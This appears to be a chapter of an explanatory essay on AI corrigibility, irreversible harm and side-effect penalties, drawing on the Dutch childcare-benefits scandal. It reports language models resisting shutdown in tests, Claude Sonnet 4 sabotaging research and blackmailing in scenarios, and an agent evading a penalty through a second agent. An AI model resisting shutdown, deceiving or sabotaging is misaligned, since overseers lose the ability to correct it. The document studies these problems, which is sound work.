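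The game assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself whether to continue. The game also consists of one decision, whereas an agent may make hundreds in a day. Most importantly, the game assumes that the robot's designers have given it the goal of serving the human. A language model that learned its behaviour from text and rewards may not have that goal, so the result specifies how a safe system should work rather than predicting how existing systems will behave.

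### If the robot is uncertain about the wrong things

Ryan Carey accepted the mathematics but objected to relying on it. A shutdown button is there for when the designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the beliefs that are supposed to make the system allow shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a simple programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach in which a robot serves a human whose goals it has to infer.

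In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact that only the human knows. A correctly programmed system takes the human's advice because the advice reveals which value is correct. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has written a plus instead of a minus, so the system calculates that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Since both values are greater than 1, the system chooses the risky act whatever the human advises.

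The faulty system is still uncertain and treats the human's advice as information, but the risky act is the better choice under every possibility it considers. The combination of a faulty system and a true value of −50 occurs 5 percent of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would do better never to start the system.

Adding an off switch makes no difference if the system decides whether to obey it. Being off is worth 0, which the faulty system also rates below carrying on. If the designers hard-code the shutdown, however, the order takes effect regardless of what the system calculates. The human can then ask for the safe act first and order a shutdown if the system heads for the risky one. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one is shut down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

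The hard-coded switch fails if the system can find a way around it. Carey tried to fix this with rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut itself down, which makes it useless. A more careful scheme gives the system a reward equal to what it expected from continuing, which should make it indifferent to the switch. This works if bypassing the switch would reduce the system's reward even slightly, but fails if the system would gain even slightly, perhaps by using the switch's computing resources for something else.

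Carey's objection also applies to ordinary software. The hospital program could have been designed to take doctors' objections into account. But if its designers had defined need as future cost, and left only the amount each patient would cost uncertain, it would still have misinterpreted those objections, because it would have treated a doctor's complaint about a sick patient as evidence about the patient's bills.

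Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrongly specified models as a subject for later work. Carey's alternative is to make shutdown depend on one small component that engineers can check thoroughly, instead of on everything the system believes. Engineers put a limit on deletion in a database service rather than in an agent's instructions for the same reason. This approach is less elegant than building a system whose objective leads it to accept correction, but it needs far fewer things to go right. The two can also be combined, since a system with a good incentive to leave its switch alone has less incentive to look for a way around it.

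### Why some models resist shutdown

In shutdown tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models sometimes interfered with a mechanism about to stop them, in some cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. Other models complied. Researchers disagree about what these results mean.

On one reading, the models have learned a drive to finish their tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing a task and gives it nothing for stopping halfway, so training may favour whatever keeps the work going. As in the coffee example, a model would not need to fear death to resist being switched off. Its behaviour would resemble that of the coding models that kept searching for leaked answers after the leak had been closed.

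The other reading is that the tests confuse the models. A typical test gives a model a task and then announces a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without making clear which instruction has priority. The scenario may also resemble science fiction, which is common in the models' training data. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

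The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television in 2024 that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human through a website to solve it and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls this account "wildly misleading" and contrasts it with the transcripts of the experiment. The contrast is a good reason to read the original record of any alarming test, although one exaggerated account does not show what happened in other experiments.

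There is direct evidence that stories about AI affect how models behave. Kutasov and colleagues found that in their test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the stories did not have to be about blackmail for this to happen.

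Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that the rewards in later training were not the main cause of the misbehaviour, because the models' behaviour continued to improve during reinforcement learning. This is evidence against a learned drive, at least for those models. But their tests measured blackmail, sabotage and framing, not resistance to shutdown, and other models have learned to cheat from reinforcement learning. The result may not hold for models that spend much more of their training on long tasks.

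Unclear instructions probably explain some of the resistance, but they are a poor explanation for models that resisted after being told to allow the shutdown. Resistance would still be worrying if models were imitating fiction, because the off switch would still be disabled, and real emergencies may resemble films more than ordinary work does. Some failures to stop involve neither explanation. Summer Yue's agent, for example, ignored her messages, but there is no sign that it was protecting itself.

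The right repair depends on why a model resists shutdown. If the cause is confusion, developers could state which instruction takes priority, and if it is the influence of fiction, they could change the training documents. A drive to finish tasks would require different rewards, such as full credit for stopping when someone asks. To find the cause, researchers could give a model the same shutdown test before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks, with the priority stated plainly and no dramatic details. Resistance that came mainly from confusion and stories should almost disappear in both versions, while resistance that came from a learned drive should be stronger after the training.

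## Undoing the harm after the system has stopped

Stopping a system prevents further harm but does not repair the harm already done. An insurer that switches off a faulty claims agent still has to find the people whose claims the agent wrongly refused, work out what each of them lost and make up for those losses.

| Repair requires | Example | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| A backup | A deleted booking database | Recent entries, and the days without it |
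| Money | A claim the insurer wrongly refused | Whatever the claimant went without |
| A corrected record | A false entry in a fraud register | Chances the person missed in the meantime |
| Something that does not exist | Months in jail, or a death | All of it |

One error can cause several of these harms. If Angela Lipps wins her lawsuit, money may replace her home and car, but nothing can give back her months in jail.

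Delay can also turn a repairable harm into a permanent one. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses a man €900 for medicine. If it notices within a week, it can pay him and apologise. After three months he may have borrowed the money at high interest. After a year he may have lost his flat or his health, and the €900 is then only a small part of what he is owed.

### Errors that have spread to other files

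Correcting a record helps only if everyone who uses the information gets the correction. Suppose a benefits office wrongly registers a woman as a fraudster and sends the entry to five agencies, each of which passes it on to three more. That makes 20 copies besides the original. The office finds its mistake and sends a correction by the same route, and each agency has a 90 percent chance of processing it and passing it on. On average, three or four copies will still be wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

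The remaining copies can also bring the error back. If the office later compares its files with those of an agency that missed the correction, the old entry will look like independent evidence against her. Real offices may not know who has copies, because employees download and forward spreadsheets.

If a model has been trained on the false entries, correcting the database does not change the model until someone retrains it. If other developers train their own models on its scores, the error can persist in systems whose makers have never seen the woman's file.

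A model is harder still to correct once its developer has published its weights (its parameters). The developer can ask websites to take the file down, which makes it harder to find, and can publish a corrected version. But people who already have the old file can keep using it, and those who want to misuse the model have the most reason to do so. Many will also have trained the model further or compressed it, which changes the weights, so a search for exact copies will miss these versions.

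Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it and repair faults that its developer ignores. But a developer can't undo publication, whereas one that offers a model only through its own servers can still publish the weights later.

### The value of waiting

Economists can calculate what it is worth to keep such a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wilderness. People who dam a valley cannot get it back, so if they may later learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. This extra value is called quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to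 learn.

Suppose publishing a model's weights today would bring a benefit of 10, with a 30 percent chance of also causing a permanent loss of 30. The expected value is

10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1

This is positive, so a simple calculation favours publishing. But suppose the developer could instead spend some months finding out for certain whether the model is safe, and publish only if it is. The delay reduces the benefit to 9, so waiting is worth

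0.7 × 9 = 6.3

Now suppose the developer offers the model through its own servers and could repair any harm at a loss of 5. Acting at once is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, which is better than waiting. Acting at once remains better as long as that loss is less than about 12.3. The argument therefore supports caution only about acts that are difficult or impossible to undo, and it supports going ahead with many others.

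Waiting helps only if the developer learns something before publishing. If the developer waited and learned nothing, the expected value would be 9 − 9 = 0, which is worse than publishing today. Tests that caught a dangerous model half the time and never raised a false alarm would raise the expected value of waiting to 3.15. If they caught a dangerous model less than about 16 percent of the time, publishing today would be better.

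*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, a similar measure that economists use for investments. Quasi-option value is what learning adds once someone has decided to wait, which in the example is 6.3 − 0 = 6.3. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 6.3 − 1 = 5.3. Someone deciding whether to wait needs the Dixit–Pindyck value because it subtracts what they give up by not acting.

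The example leaves out most of what people argue about. Waiting can itself do harm, for instance if the model would have helped doctors find cancers earlier. The example assumes that delay reduces the benefit by only 1, but if delay reduced it from 10 to less than about 1.4, publishing at once would be better. A rival might publish a similar model first, in which case waiting would prevent no harm. Some dangers become visible only once a model is in use. The calculation also adds up gains and losses as if they went to the same people, but a developer may collect most of the benefit while strangers suffer the loss.

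The answer also depends on the chance of the permanent loss. Publishing at once is better if that chance is below about 5 percent, but for a new kind of system, few people could say with any confidence whether it is 3 percent or 10 percent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a new technology, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits have come to depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

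Collingridge advised people to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer decisions whose mistakes would show up soon and be easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A hospital following his advice might rent software for ranking patients for one year rather than ten, and keep some nurses in practice at ranking patients without it rather than close the department that used to do the work.

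The main objection to this kind of flexibility is that it costs money and can make a technology less useful. The nurses' practice takes time, and a short contract usually costs more per year. Some systems, such as a shared medical record, are valuable mainly because everyone uses the same one, so maintaining alternatives would defeat their purpose. Collingridge's advice does not settle how much flexibility is worth paying for. Arrow and Fisher's method can put a price on it, but it requires probabilities that are hardest to estimate when the technology is new.

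Another weakness of Collingridge's advice is that it assumes someone who sees a mistake will want to fix it and have the power to do so. People may leave a mistake uncorrected even when fixing it would cost little. Dutch officials could have stopped wrongly demanding money from parents years before they did, at far lower cost than repairing the harm afterward.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

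The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. Between about 2005 and 2019, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and told them to repay everything, often tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 a learned system helped choose which parents to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), this self-learning risk classification model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of its categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without any information from the system about why a score was high. An inaccurate application is a poor sign of fraud, since honest people make mistakes on forms.

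The score only led to a check, and the disaster that followed came from the law and the conduct of officials. Until the country's highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019, the tax authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small shortcoming. A family that had received €12,000 and could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share might owe the full €12,000. Officials also stopped payments without assessing the individual case, demanded too many documents, or failed to ask for missing ones. The government now uses these practices as criteria for deciding who was a victim.

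For some families the debt then grew. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes how the authority reclaimed large sums from one mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. It recovered part of the money by withholding her other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance. Each recovery left her less to live on while new demands arrived, and the court in The Hague called this a snowball effect.

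It is hard to measure how much of the harm the model caused. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Q&A about its report, calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The wrongful demands began years before the model was introduced, and officials also found parents in other ways, such as by investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency. The model did make it easier to single out people without Dutch citizenship, and its score made the choice look objective. But even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents to officials who demanded everything back over a small mistake.

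Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did similar harm without machine learning. It spread people's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayments from many people only because their earnings had varied during the year.

#### Warnings and the end of the model

Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in an internal memo in March 2017 that the authority had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. That August, the National Ombudsman also criticised the group's treatment, and newspapers and broadcasters began covering the story in September 2018. These warnings were about how officials behaved, and the model attracted attention only later. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully. The tax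 authority stopped using the model that year. In January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal.

At least three years passed between a clear internal warning and the end of the model. Wiener worried that people would learn too late what a machine was doing. In this case, Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, knew that parents were being treated unlawfully, and the delay came because people with the power to act did not use it. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage.

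#### Five years of compensation

The repair has already taken more than five years, longer than the model stayed in use after Palmen's memo. An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, but many more came forward. The table combines figures from the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), with later ones from Palmen's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

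| | Parents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for compensation | 69,577 | End of 2025 |
| Had the result of a full assessment, or withdrew | 69,218 | End of 2025 |
| Recognised as victims | 43,753 | End of 2025 |
| Compensated for additional damage | 3,348 | End of 2025 |
| Claimed for additional damage | Over 20,000 | 1 June 2026 |
| Expected to claim in total | 26,000 | |

By April 2021, more than 31,000 parents had applied, but the ministry had finished only 1,607 assessments. It has now nearly finished them all. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. About 60 percent got the minimum, and payments totalled more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Public bodies had also cancelled about €1.06 billion of the families' debts.

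These payments include standard amounts for damage, such as €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted. A parent who lost a house, a business or their health can claim more, but this second stage has been much slower. A committee used to examine each loss individually, and Palmen told parliament that finishing the claims that way would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government therefore moved most claims to two routes that pay fixed amounts for each kind of loss. Parents either tell their story to a foundation, which then works out the damage, or enter their losses on a website.

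The foundation originally planned to reach 14,000 settlements in 2025 but reached about 1,300. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the foundation was closing around 300 cases a month and needed at least 675 to meet the government's target of offering everyone compensation by the end of 2027. The website can make an offer within a month, while the foundation takes about three, but four out of five parents choose the foundation, perhaps because they would rather talk to someone after an office judged them by a form.

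Financial penalties have not made the state much faster. Parents can claim a payment when it misses a legal deadline, and it had paid more than €59 million by the end of 2025. The penalties do not solve the shortage of trained staff or the problem of missing files, and in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that they no longer worked as an incentive.

The state may also have paid many people who were not victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings). It also reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for real victims. At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million, over a third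 of the total. Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about whether the authority had written to parents before stopping their benefits. She argues that its mailing records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied.

Finding out how many families the scandal harmed would require reassessing every parent. Palmen refuses to order this because it would frighten people who have been promised that they can keep the money. The decision is reasonable, but it means that nobody may ever know the number. A generous minimum payment gets money to victims quickly and inevitably pays some others too. Strict checks would have avoided that, but the tax authority had ruined these families through such checks.

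Money does not repair all of the harm. Some of the families lost their children to foster care, and as of September 2026 the government had paused its promised review of all those files (EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026)). One couple's daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home. A review might reunite other families, but it could not replace the years they spent apart.

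The state had already accepted liability to the mother whose debts had kept growing, and had compensated her. In November 2026 the court in The Hague held the state liable to her children too. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that its ruling did not make the state liable to every affected child. It has not yet set damages because it lacks the information to work out what the children lost.

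### Building reversibility into an objective

Some AI researchers have tried to prevent irreversible harm by subtracting a penalty from the system's objective when an action closes off too many possibilities. Designers then do not have to list everything the system must not break.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They define the reachability of a state *s* from a state *x*, written *R*(*x*; *s*), by how quickly and reliably the system could get from *x* to *s*. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the current state *c* with a baseline *b*, such as the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing:

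penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*))

Suppose a robot on a small grid must reach a door, and a box is in the way. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the door and loses 1 for every step. The short route takes four steps and pushes the box into a corner, where the robot can never get it out. The long route takes six steps and pushes the box aside, where the robot can push it back. Without any further penalty, the robot takes the short route, because it scores 6 points and the long route scores 4.

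This example counts only the position of the box, which can be in the centre, at the side or in the corner. If the robot does nothing or takes the long route, it can still reach all three positions. After the short route it can reach only one, so the penalty is 2/3. If the designers multiply the penalty by 6, the short route scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the long one still scores 4. Any multiplier above 3 makes the robot take the long route, although nobody told it that the box mattered.

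Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related method, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It uses a set of auxiliary goals besides the real one. The system does not pursue them, but pays a penalty if an action changes how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalty for an action *a* in a state *s* as

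PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

Here *a*₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing, and *Qᵢ* is the most reward the system could expect to earn for auxiliary goal *i* after the action. The penalty is divided by a scaling factor, such as the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀), and multiplied by λ. The system maximises its ordinary reward minus this scaled penalty, so a larger λ makes it more cautious.

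In the grid, suppose the auxiliary goals are to have the box in the centre and to have it at the side, and that each route counts as a single action. If the robot could still earn 8 and 6 for these goals after doing nothing, the scaling factor is 14. Pushing the box into the corner reduces both to 0, for a scaled penalty of 14/14 = 1. Pushing it aside might change them to 7 and 7, for a penalty of 2/14, or about 0.14. With a λ of 4, the short route scores 2 and the long one about 3.4.

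Unlike relative reachability, this method also penalises increases in what the agent can do, so it discourages gaining power as well as breaking things. For example, an agent that gave itself administrator rights over a whole company would be penalised because it could then do far more than before.

The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what people care about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes Turner's later account of the method, reports that even randomly generated goals made agents cautious but still effective in grid worlds. This is probably because an action that ruins the ability to do many unrelated things will often also ruin something people wanted. Grid worlds contain few things, though, so this is weak evidence about how the method would work in a hospital or a city.

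Both methods can go wrong in several ways.

- **The baseline can reward undoing good work.** Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the robot did nothing, the vase is broken there, so the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step prevents this, but may miss harm that develops later.
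- **An agent can act through another agent.** The penalty in attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could do. It might build a second agent to do the damage while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged.
- **Some irreversible acts are good.** A gardening robot that pulls up an invasive weed is supposed to get rid of it for good, and a strong penalty would discourage that.
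- **The system may count the wrong things as reversible.** A program that tracked only bank balances would treat the Dutch demands for repayment as easy to undo, because the state could always send the money back. The lost homes and the children in foster care would not appear in its calculation.

The last of these brings back the original difficulty. Designers no longer have to list every harm, but they still have to choose which states or abilities the system tracks, and the system isn't penalized for harm that doesn't affect them.

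Overman and Bayati add that attainable utility preservation requires calculating the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ and does not guarantee how often harm will occur. Calculating those results is feasible for a robot and a box, but not for an agent that can write any program or send any email. Their method replaces the calculated values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models, and adjusts λ according to how often things go wrong. In tests with language-model agents, it kept violations close to a chosen rate. But its penalty measures how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious alternative, so it can be large even when the action is easy to undo.

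Developers of today's commercial agents show little sign of using either of the original penalties. They mostly rely on limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions, confirmation requests and delayed deletion. Someone has to identify the dangerous actions in advance, which the penalties were supposed to make unnecessary, but engineers can test these limits, for example by checking whether a deleted database can be restored.
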